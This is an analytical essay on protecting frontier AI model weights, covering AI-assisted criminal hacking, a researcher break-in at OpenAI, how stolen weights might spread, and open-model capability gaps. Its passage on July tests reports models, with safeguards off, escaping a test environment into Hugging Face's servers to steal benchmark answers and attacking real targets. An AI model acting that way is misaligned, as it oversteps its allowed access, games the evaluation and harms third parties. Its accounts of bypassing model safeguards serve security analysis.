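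Companies also race one another. SL3 should stop most corporate spies, so it could make a lead over other companies somewhat more valuable. The effect is probably small, because leading developers already compete fiercely and nobody has publicly caught one of them stealing another's weights.

The objection could be wrong even at SL5. *AI Security Priorities* argues that a theft could wipe out years of technological advantage and make the race worse. A country that loses its lead this way may rush to get it back. A developer with a secure lead can also use some of it for testing, which is much riskier if a rival can steal each new model as soon as it is ready.

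## Criminal hackers and the effect of AI tools on their skill

In 2024, RAND set the benchmark for SL3, the security level meant to stop organised criminals. These groups still did most of their hacking by hand at the time. They now use AI models for much of it, so defences that would have stopped them in 2024 may not be enough next year.

### What gangs could do without AI

A ransomware gang breaks into a company's network, encrypts its files and demands money for the key. Most gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them, and some extortion groups, such as ShinyHunters, skip the encryption.

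Different people usually carry out different parts of a ransomware attack, so nobody has to be good at all of it. Brokers sell stolen logins, "affiliates" use them to break in and take the data, and a core group gets a share of each ransom for writing the ransomware and running the website where stolen files appear.

Criminal hackers usually get in through stolen passwords, tricked employees and flaws that the victim has not fixed. In February 2024, an affiliate of a gang called ALPHV used stolen credentials to log in to Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, through a page that did not require a second proof of identity. The intruder spent nine days inside before encrypting anything, and the company's owner paid a ransom of about $22 million. The core group then disappeared with all of it, leaving the affiliate unpaid and, he claimed, still holding four terabytes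 of data. Criminals sometimes use zero-days too. In 2023 the Clop gang used one in a popular file-transfer program to steal from more than 2,000 organisations.

A gang that stole a frontier model's weights could threaten to publish them. Encrypting the developer's copy would achieve little, because the developer has others. The developer would badly want to prevent publication, but even if it paid, it could never be sure that the gang had deleted the weights. When British police seized the LockBit gang's servers in 2024, they found data from victims who had already paid.

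The gang might make more by selling the weights to a government. Banerjee guesses $100 million or more, which is over four times the Change Healthcare ransom, but the gang would have to find such a buyer without intelligence agencies noticing.

The gang could also keep the weights and use them in its own attacks. Criminals already steal access to AI. Anthropic found that ShinyHunters affiliates had used an access key taken from a victim to run attacks for about three weeks. If a gang had the weights, the developer couldn't cut it off by cancelling a key, but the gang would have to pay for the computers to run the model.

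### Criminals who have gone after AI companies

The October break-ins at Fireworks AI exposed some customers' incomplete models. This is the closest criminals are known to have come to obtaining the kind of asset a frontier developer holds. In an earlier case, in 2023, an intruder stole product secrets from OpenAI after getting into an internal discussion forum, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds its models (ITPro, *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*).

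Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse has a more deliberate example. A Russian-speaking criminal operation had been robbing hotel-booking and payment companies, and in one case took about 26 gigabytes of data, for which it hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million. It then broke into an AI vendor's testing system and stole the keys to several developers' models. From the same machines, it attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but failed after trying more than a dozen routes.

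Others have gained access with less effort. According to Fortune (2026), a handful of users in a private chat group reportedly got access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They could use the model but did not have its weights.

### Small groups with more reach

Anthropic concluded from its investigations that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It also thinks investigators can no longer judge from the quality of an operation whether a state is behind it. These are some of the cases it relied on:

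| Attacker | What they achieved | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, including political organisations and their suppliers | Helped write an exploit for an unknown flaw, searched for weaknesses and built a search engine for stolen personal data |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Took data on about 200 customers of one software company, then login tokens for more than 40 organisations in 34 hours | Did nearly all of the work |
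| A small group in China that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month | Looked for flaws around the clock, then wrote and tested exploits |

The hacktivist had the money and manpower of OC2, RAND's grade for a lone professional. The whole campaign ran for a month on stolen AI keys. But its results look more like OC3, because the hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw against at least four websites, and RAND gave an OC2 attacker a low chance of finding and using a zero-day.

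The Chinese group was spying, not stealing for profit, but its methods matter for criminals as well. Anthropic's security standard excludes about ten non-state groups on the grounds that they have a state's resources or backing and can develop new attacks with zero-days. If a few students with an AI model can find zero-days, more groups will be able to develop such attacks each year, even without a state's resources or backing. Anthropic would then have to either stop attacks it had expected only from a few exceptional groups or exclude many more attackers from its standard.

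Attacks also became faster. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. xAI took 17 days to notice from its logs what Xuechen Li had copied, and a review that slow would come too late to stop an attack like this.

However, Anthropic picked its most notable cases, and most of the victims were easier targets than a frontier developer. It also acknowledges that none of the operations used a kind of attack new to defenders. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from them. AI most clearly provided labour, which let a few attackers go after many more victims.

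More attempts are dangerous even if each is no better than before. But the Russian-speaking group used similar methods against all thirty AI companies, so its attempts were not independent. A defence that the companies shared could have stopped every attempt, while a shared weakness would have let the group into all of them.

### How three researchers got into OpenAI

The clearest test of a frontier developer's defences is Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI in July 2026, which became public in September. CBS News reported that three researchers carried it out. They describe it in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob.

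On 23 July, researchers looking for flaws at AI companies began examining the software behind OpenAI's public help forum. Claude Opus 4.8 found a flaw in it but could not produce an attack that worked reliably. Anthropic then released Opus 5, and the researchers used it to develop a working attack overnight (Bradbury, 2026, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*). A separate mistake in OpenAI's login system let them go from the forum into employees' ChatGPT accounts, one of which was connected to the company's internal code. They proposed one harmless change to that code to prove they had been there, then stopped, less than 72 hours after the first discovery.

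As far as anyone has reported, the break-in did not expose weights. 中新经纬's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the Journal's sources said the code repository holds OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but should not contain weights. OpenAI's review found only "limited" reading of code changes and of information about private repositories.

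The researchers could have gone further, but Plumb notes in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026) that they did not read the source code or test what else they could reach, which might have included employees' emails and Slack messages. A criminal could have searched those messages for the names of people who work with the weights. The researchers never tested OpenAI's remaining defences, so nobody knows how well those defences would have held.

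OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and paid a bounty of $6,500. Its bug bounty programme protects researchers who report flaws, but OpenAI pointed out that the programme explicitly excluded the forum and that the bounty was only for the flaw in its own systems. A criminal could presumably have sold the same access for far more.

How much Claude contributed to the break-in is disputed. In *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (2026), Trent argues that people chose the target and found the way in, while Claude helped write one part of the attack. He also points out that a fix for the forum's flaw already existed, but nobody had treated it as a security fix, so the forum was still running the old version. Both points are fair, and the three attackers were skilled professionals, unlike many of the people in Anthropic's cases. But they attacked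 the same flaw with two versions of Claude and succeeded only with the newer one. This is one case, not a controlled experiment, but it suggests how quickly a new model can turn a known weakness into a break-in.

### Measuring what the models can do

ExploitGym, a benchmark published in May 2026, tests whether models can turn 898 real flaws in popular software into working attacks. Willison (2026) quotes the results in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 flaws (17 percent), GPT-5.5 with 120 (13 percent), GPT-5.4 with 54, and each of the other models with fewer than 15.

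Those results are half a year old, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, the best model was more than ten times as successful as most of the others, which shows why a gang might want a particular company's weights. The British and American test in July found a similar gap between the strongest closed models and Kimi K3.

Models can also attack with very little human direction. In a British government test in July, Mythos 5 and other models ran one challenge 122 times with internet access and without their normal safeguards. In ten of the runs, a model took action against real targets, ai.rud.is reports. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but it picked the wrong project.

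OpenAI had a worse accident that month. While it was testing models on ExploitGym with their safeguards off, the models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, to steal the answers. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

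No human planned the attack, so an operator's skill did not limit what the models could do. A gang would not start inside OpenAI, with its computing power and an unreleased model, but it might get some of the same results with a good model and no safeguards. The Decoder reports that two OpenAI researchers expect malicious actors to copy the approach deliberately soon. Barry writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that he and his colleagues at the research group Epoch AI already expected frontier models to be capable of such an attack, based on benchmarks and expert assessments.

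### Can defenders keep up?

Defenders have the same tools. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues in *The Defender’s Window* that companies which act quickly could make the internet more secure than it has ever been. OpenAI temporarily moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defence and found some serious problems, according to 第一财经's *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), another Chinese account of the break-in. It has since brought in outside firms to test its systems. One is Hacktron, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). OpenAI is also offering other defenders $1 billion in credits through its *Daybreak* programme.

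A developer has advantages over a gang. It can read its own source code, attack its own systems without hiding, and use its best model before anyone else can. But it also depends on software that other people write and maintain, and finding flaws faster doesn't help if nobody installs the fixes. The forum's flaw had a fix the year before Hacktron found it.

Another reply is that the strongest models have safeguards against hacking. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models; the attackers in its report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber only to approved users (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). Such restrictions give defenders a head start.

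Older models seem much easier to misuse. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* analyses more than 1,000 sessions in which attackers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models flagged a policy violation only ten times, and the attackers broke into at least 14 companies.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, the American models it tried were too restricted to be useful, so it turned to an open Chinese model, according to Tech Brew's *A tale of two AIs and an unexpected hack*. Criminals can switch to open models too, so safeguards on closed models limit them only to roughly what the best open model can do, and that level keeps rising. A gang that stole a frontier model's weights would escape even this limit, and could use the model to attack other developers.

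Criminals who break in can steal terabytes from a company that isn't monitoring its network, as ShinyHunters affiliates did from a technology provider. But a limit on outgoing data slows a skilled hacker as much as an unskilled one, provided neither can change it. AI doesn't make the connection any faster, and it can't touch a physical login key or carry a drive out of a data centre. It helps attackers much more against defences that rely on flaws being hard to find, or on staff reacting before the intruder's next move. A developer worried about AI-assisted gangs should therefore put more of its money into physical limits and automatic blocks.

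### If the same defences stop fewer gangs

Suppose that a gang has a 30 percent chance of beating each independent layer of security, that three gangs try in a year, and that AI then raises the chance to 45 percent and doubles the number of gangs. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Gangs | Chance of beating each layer | Layers | Chance that at least one gang gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
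| Before | 3 | 30% | 2 | 25% |
| After, with the same defences | 6 | 45% | 2 | 74% |
| After, with one more layer | 6 | 45% | 3 | 44% |
| After, with two more layers | 6 | 45% | 4 | 22% |

In this example, a developer would have to go from SL3's two layers to SL4's four just to keep criminals' chance of success about as low as before. SL4 disrupts research and sales far more than SL3 does, so this would undermine the premise that developers can stop weaker attackers without greatly disrupting their own work.

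Attackers would still differ in capability, because top-tier states use AI too and have advantages that a model can't give a gang, such as recruits inside the target company, the power to intercept communications, and protection from arrest. Partial security would still stop some attackers, but a developer would have to keep paying for improvements to stop the same ones. Anyone who argues that partial security is enough for now should therefore specify which models and attackers they mean by "now".

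If attackers improve, a developer that promises only to maintain a fixed list of controls will protect its weights less each year. Promising to stop organised criminals would oblige it to keep up with them. The developer could check whether it has kept up by using each new model to attack its own systems before releasing it. An annual test would be too infrequent, since Hacktron's results changed overnight when Opus 5 came out.

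## How stolen weights could spread after a first theft

A gang that can't break into a developer may still get the weights from somebody who did. The argument for partial security therefore needs its fifth premise, that a state that steals the weights will usually keep them to itself. There are five main ways in which others could get the state's copy:

| Route | Who gets the weights at first | What holds it back | Nearest precedent |
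|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | One buyer, or a few | The buyer may talk or resell | The A.Q. Khan network |
| Gift to an ally or proxy | One government or armed group | The giver loses control of the file | China's gift of a bomb design to Pakistan |
| Release to harm the owner | Anyone | The thief gives up its own advantage | Russia's release of stolen Democratic Party emails in 2016 |
| Leak by the thief's own staff | One rival, or anyone | Fear of punishment | The LLaMA and Mistral leaks |
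| Theft from the thief | One more thief | The thief's own security | Possibly the theft of the NSA's hacking tools |

A sale adds only one holder, but the buyer can then pass the file on by any of the same routes. Even if five routes each had only an independent 5 percent chance of spreading the weights, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 percent.

The more widely a state shares stolen weights internally, the greater the risk that staff will leak them. After outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April, David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that it "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had access, so he thought thousands of people probably did. A government that gave stolen weights to its army, its spies and its leading technology companies would have a similar problem, and its people would have the weights, not just access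 to the model.

### How much of the benefit survives

Suppose a top-tier state steals the weights with probability s, and that, if it does, they then reach everyone else with probability q. Weaker actors end up with the weights despite the developer's defences only if both things happen, which has probability s × q. In all other cases denial works in full, so it keeps this fraction of its value:

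1 − sq

With s = 0.8 and q = 0.25, that is 80 percent.

| | q = 0 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 100% | 88% | 75% | 63% | 50% |
| s = 0.8 | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| s = 1 | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

As q nears 1, the fraction falls toward 1 − s, the chance that no top-tier state steals the weights. If a state is certain to steal them and they are certain to spread, shutting out criminals achieves nothing. The security reviews reported in December put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so a high s is reasonable and most of the disagreement should be about q.

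The model makes several assumptions, and the answer is sensitive to some of them.

This calculation assumes there is only one thief. If three states each steal the weights with probability 0.8 and each stolen copy spreads with probability 0.25, all independently, the chance that no copy spreads is (1 − 0.8 × 0.25)³, or 51 percent. Keeping out a mid-tier state is therefore worth more than just preventing its own misuse of the model, because it also removes a possible source of leaks. A stolen copy is probably more likely to spread from North Korea, which has sold missiles and always needs cash, than from China.

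It also treats the spread as all or nothing. Giving the weights to one ally adds one term to the risk formula, and if the ally is careful, denying them to others remains nearly as valuable. Giving them to a reckless armed group could reduce that value much more.

The formula also leaves out time. A 5 percent chance of a leak each year comes to about 40 percent over ten years, so q has to be defined over a specific period. But a late leak does less damage than an early one if defenders use the time to prepare. If a share d of the dangerous period has passed before the weights spread, the fraction becomes 1 − sq(1 − d). With s = 0.8, q = 0.25 and d = 0.5, that is 90 percent. The dangerous period ends when defenders have caught up with what the stolen model can do, which may be after the developer has released a better one.

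Finally, it assumes that the developer's defences don't affect q. They might raise q, because a buyer who can't steal the weights will pay more for someone else's copy.

### Two models that leaked

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case. A week later somebody posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. Futurism thought the source was most likely someone Meta had given early access. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta filed takedown requests. The file-sharing links kept working, and within about a week of the leak a programmer had a version running on a laptop.

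The Mistral leak, in January 2024, also began with someone outside the company who had permission to use the model. A model called "Miqu" appeared on 4chan, and people who tried it suspected that it was Mistral's. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The leaked copy was a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. Even so, The Decoder wrote that in most tests it matched or beat the best model Mistral had published, and that in one benchmark only GPT-4 did better.

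These leaks were easy because Meta and Mistral had given the weights to outsiders, many people wanted them, and whoever posted them gained admirers and had little reason to fear prison. By contrast, people with access to a state's copy of a frontier model could expect a long prison sentence, or worse, for sharing it.

The leaked models were also small. LLaMA's largest version takes up about 130 gigabytes, a twelfth of Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. A frontier model as large as Kimi K3 could still spread, since a home connection of 100 megabits per second could download it in about a day and a half. Fewer people could run it, but a criminal group could rent the machines.

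The leaks are therefore good evidence of what happens after someone publishes weights, and poor evidence of whether a state would publish them.

### The NSA's hacking tools

The hacking tools that the US National Security Agency lost are a better precedent for a state secret. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of them and tried to auction the rest, but the auction attracted very little money. On 14 April 2017 the group released a much more powerful set for free, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows.

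The NSA had warned Microsoft, which issued a fix a month before the release, but many users didn't install it. By 25 April, more than 200,000 machines had a backdoor from the collection, according to the security company mnemonic (2017). Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) put the number of machines infected with one of the tools at more than 400,000, in about 150 countries, before the attack that made the leak famous.

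That attack was WannaCry, the North Korean ransomware, which spread on 12 May and disrupted British hospitals. NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, followed on 27 June. The American and British governments attributed it to Russia's military. It targeted Ukraine but spread to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. Within eleven weeks of its publication, two hostile states had used the agency's once-secret exploit, and any criminal could download it.

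Others also improved the published NSA tools. De Tomas Colatin notes in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* that someone adapted one tool to work on newer Cisco software than the NSA had built it for. By early 2018 a researcher had adapted others to work on versions of Windows going back to 2000 and added them to a free hacking toolkit. People do the same with published weights when they retrain a model or compress it to run on cheaper machines.

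An analyst at Tripwire judged from the software the tools relied on that they were three or four years old when the group released them, but they were still very effective. An old model might likewise still be very effective for someone who wants help with a known biological weapon.

Stolen weights differ from hacking tools in two ways that matter for q. First, a spy agency has to send a hacking tool to its target's computer to use it, and the target may capture it. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* quotes a former NSA employee's fear that a target would discover the exploit and turn it against the United States. A state can use stolen weights without sending them anywhere. Second, a leaked tool is easier to defend against. Microsoft could repair the flaw, which made each repaired computer safe from EternalBlue, but nobody can issue a fix that disables a stolen model.

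The Shadow Brokers have still not been publicly identified. If they worked for Russia, as many suspected, a top-tier state stole a rival's secrets and chose to publish them. If the source was an NSA insider, the case is better evidence of how well even the best-funded agency can guard a file. Either way, the publicity was deliberate. A month after the release, and days after WannaCry, the group announced that it would sell more code (Fortune, *A Group Linked to Leaking NSA Spying Tools Is Making Another Threat*, 2017).

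In 2019 the security company Symantec found that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of some of the same tools since at least March 2016, over a year before the big release. The group had apparently shared them with few others, if any. People rarely cite quiet thefts like this as precedents because they don't hear about them, so a list of famous leaks will make q look higher than it is.

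### The Khan network

The closest precedent for this scenario is nuclear, because it began with a theft on behalf of a state. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, a European company that uses centrifuges to enrich uranium. He copied the centrifuge designs and took them home to Pakistan in 1975. He then ran the laboratory that used them to enrich uranium for Pakistan's bomb.

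Pakistan kept the designs to itself for about a decade. In 1987 people linked to Khan sold centrifuge drawings and parts to Iran. North Korea received centrifuges in the 1990s, and from 1997 the network set out to supply Libya with a complete enrichment plant, reportedly for around $100 million. It also sold Libya a bomb design that was originally Chinese and that China is thought to have given to Pakistan in the early 1980s.

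In October 2003, American and allied agencies had a ship diverted to Italy because it was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. How much Pakistan's government had known is still disputed.

Khan could sell the designs because he controlled them. He had his own budget, his own foreign suppliers and the status of a national hero, and few officials could check what he shipped. A state that steals weights might likewise put them in the care of one powerful general or company director. The secrecy used to protect the stolen file from outsiders would also make it harder for the government's own auditors to check what that person did with it.

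Stolen weights are much easier to pass on than a centrifuge programme. The A.Q. Khan network needed factories in several countries to make centrifuge parts for Libya, which took years and gave intelligence agencies something to find. Libya never got its plant working. Someone selling weights would need only a drive, and the buyer could run the model within days.

But Khan's network is known to have supplied only three governments and no terrorist group, which is a partial spread in the model's terms. Its customers could pay tens of millions of dollars and had many engineers. Stolen weights could be sold to buyers with less money and fewer engineers, though Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would buy them.

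### Why a state might keep quiet, and why it might not

A state's simplest reason to keep stolen weights secret is that they are worth more to it that way. If it publishes them, its enemies get them too, including terrorists and dissidents at home.

Keeping a theft secret also preserves the thieves' chance to steal again. Banerjee points out that the developer might tighten its security after a theft, so the attackers may have only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if they had many. He thinks governments are unlikely to publish stolen weights because it would hurt them diplomatically if the world learned they had stolen an American model. The United States could respond with sanctions or by stealing something in return.

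A state may also keep its theft secret because of what the model can do. Faisal reports that this December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threaten the encryption that protects much of the world's data, and that eight technology companies urged everyone to switch to newer methods. A state whose stolen model could make such discoveries would be able to read other countries' secrets until they switched, and announcing the theft would make them switch sooner.

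These reasons are weaker for a state that can't make much use of the weights. A government with few advanced chips gains little from hoarding a model that its rival runs in thousands of copies. Publishing the model would damage an American company's sales, and the government could use whatever improvements other people made.

States have published stolen files to hurt their owners. North Korea's hackers put unreleased films and private emails from Sony Pictures online in 2014, and Russian military intelligence released the Democratic Party's emails through invented personas in 2016. In both cases the files were useful to the thief mainly for embarrassing someone else, so it lost little by publishing them. Weights are useful in themselves, which should make release less common. But publishing through similar personas would reduce the diplomatic consequences, and a government might release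 weights during a war or crisis, when it cares less about those consequences.

A state could also hand the weights to a domestic company, which could retrain the model and publish the result as its own work. Even without releasing the original weights, the company would give everyone most of the original model's capabilities.

### Would the developer notice?

Anthropic's February view that a widely available stolen copy is unlikely depends partly on the company finding out and being able to shut the copy down. Its chances of doing so depend on how the thief shares the model:

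- **A public service.** If the thief lets customers use the model on its own machines, Anthropic could recognise the model and complain to the hosting company. This is where its argument works best, at least in countries that would cooperate.
- **A public download.** Anthropic would probably hear about this within days, as Meta did with LLaMA, and it would be too late.
- **A private sale.** Anthropic might never find out. A seller who chose a handful of discreet buyers wouldn't make the model "widely available", but one buyer could be the wrong one.

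Anthropic's record of noticing security problems is mixed. In the April incident in which contractors reached Mythos Preview and other models without permission, the access path was open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, The Next Web reports. The contractors were using Anthropic's own servers, which it can monitor much more easily than a stranger's. After finding that its biology filters had been off for contractors for eleven months, Anthropic said it was now more likely that other such problems existed.

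Anthropic also pays outside firms to search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks, markets that sell them and leaked access keys. The published part of that list doesn't mention stolen weights, though the firms could presumably look for those too. They had found no universal jailbreaks by February, and Anthropic admitted it couldn't tell whether none existed or the firms hadn't got into the right places. The same doubt would apply if the firms looked for stolen weights and found none for sale.

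Anthropic's conclusion may still be right, because a top-tier state has good reasons not to share stolen weights. But Anthropic has no control over those reasons, and they could change.

### Limiting the spread

A developer can build identifying marks into a model to make copies recognisable. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. The developer can then enter the phrase into a suspicious service and check for that response. Giving each authorised copy a different mark could also show whose copy leaked.

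Watermarks help mostly by deterring open use of a stolen model. A state that wants to deny the theft has to worry that publishing or renting out the model will reveal it was stolen, and a company is less likely to pass the model off as its own. Watermarks don't help against a holder who keeps the model offline, and a thief who suspects one can try to remove it with further training. Mistral's watermark didn't stop its customer's employee from posting the file. Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, didn't demand that Hugging Face remove it, but only suggested that the poster consider giving credit.

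Takedowns reduce the number of casual users. They could do more against a frontier model than they did against LLaMA, because most people would have to rent machines to run it, and there are fewer companies renting out suitable chips than places to store a file. But cloud companies promise not to look at what their customers run, and Amazon designed its Nitro system so that its staff can't. The protection that stops technicians from seeing a developer's weights would also hide a stolen copy, so cloud companies would have to rely on checking who their customers are.

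After a theft, the most useful step may be to prepare for the weights to spread further. Microsoft's early fix protected everyone who installed it, and the company could make it because the NSA had disclosed what the agency had lost. A developer that discovers a theft knows exactly what the thief has. It could use its own copy of the model to find flaws in widely used software and get them repaired, and it could tell governments which kinds of biological help the unguarded model gives. Both steps depend on the developer discovering the theft and being willing to admit it. IBTimes UK's account criticizes the NSA for warning Microsoft but not the public, and a company with investors to reassure may be even more reluctant to disclose a theft.

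Governments could also agree not to pass weights on. The United States and China both have reason to fear a terrorist group with a frontier model that lacks safeguards, so a promise not to publish or transfer weights should be easier to keep than a promise not to steal them. Neither would have to admit to a theft, since the promise could cover all frontier weights, however a government got them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five recognised nuclear powers similarly promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone.

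Such a promise would be hard to verify, and it wouldn't bind someone like Khan. In April 2004, less than three months after Khan confessed, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws and controls that keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. The United States has also paid for equipment and training to help Pakistan guard its arsenal. The AI equivalent would be wanting a rival that has stolen the weights to guard them well. No company is likely to advise the thief, but draft security guidance such as the SL5 Task Force's is public, and a government that wanted to protect a stolen model could follow it.

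## Ways to get similar capability without stealing weights

A group that can't steal a frontier model or buy a stolen copy may be able to get similar capability in other ways. It can download an open-weight model that is a few months behind the best closed ones, pay for access to a closed model and bypass its safeguards, or wait for a company to copy a closed model's abilities and publish the result. If one of these gives the group nearly everything that stolen weights would, denying it the weights achieves little, even if the defences work perfectly.

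### How far behind open models are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer version of Kimi K3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it 93 days behind, counting from when a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, reached the same score on an index of general ability. The gap was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. On this measure, a thief who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had a better model than any free one for about two months.

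Other groups use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated a Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It had tested another, DeepSeek V4, in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

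| Source | Open model | Ability | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| Epoch AI, May | The best since January | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September | Several | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Digital Watch, on an April test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months at release |
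| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months at release |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may overstate how capable the open models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by this summer. Barry's later figure, which comes from a different test, doesn't show any further narrowing.

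An average score can also hide the lack of a particular skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

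That advantage didn't last long. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic had announced the first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but an outside experiment supports their finding. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

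The gap in biology is harder to judge. AISI warns against inferring other abilities from its hacking results, and CAISI gives no figure in months for biology. GLM-5.2, an open model, scored 91 percent on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Mythos Preview scored 93 percent. They scored 21 and 57 percent, respectively, on building software attacks. An open model may therefore already have most of the textbook knowledge that a biological weapon requires. These scores don't show whether it is as good at helping someone whose experiment has failed, and novices in the 2026 laboratory trial benefited much less from AI than novices who only had to write a plan.

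### The safeguards on open models

A published model, like a stolen one, runs without its developer's filters or monitoring, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Recent open models refuse inconsistently even without tampering. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose but never refused during ten tasks that involved building an attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time using simple techniques that failed against Claude.

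Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the protection most likely to survive publication of a model's weights. A lasting gap between published and unpublished models is therefore most likely in biology, because a developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses more easily than it can stop a good programming model from understanding software flaws.

Supporters of open models reply that defenders use them too. Hugging Face used them after OpenAI's models broke into its servers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, who calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The article also reports that the White House's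 voluntary reviews of cyber risk cover some closed frontier models but apparently no open ones so far.

### Distillation, and how it reaches everyone

To distil a closed model, a company sends it a very large number of questions, keeps the answers and trains its own model to respond in the same way. The company's model can pick up whatever shows in the answers, such as how to work through a mathematical proof or repair a program. The company learns little about anything the closed model refuses to discuss.

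On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the companies spread their requests over many accounts and platforms.

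In February, Anthropic had similarly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use, so an individual account might not stand out.

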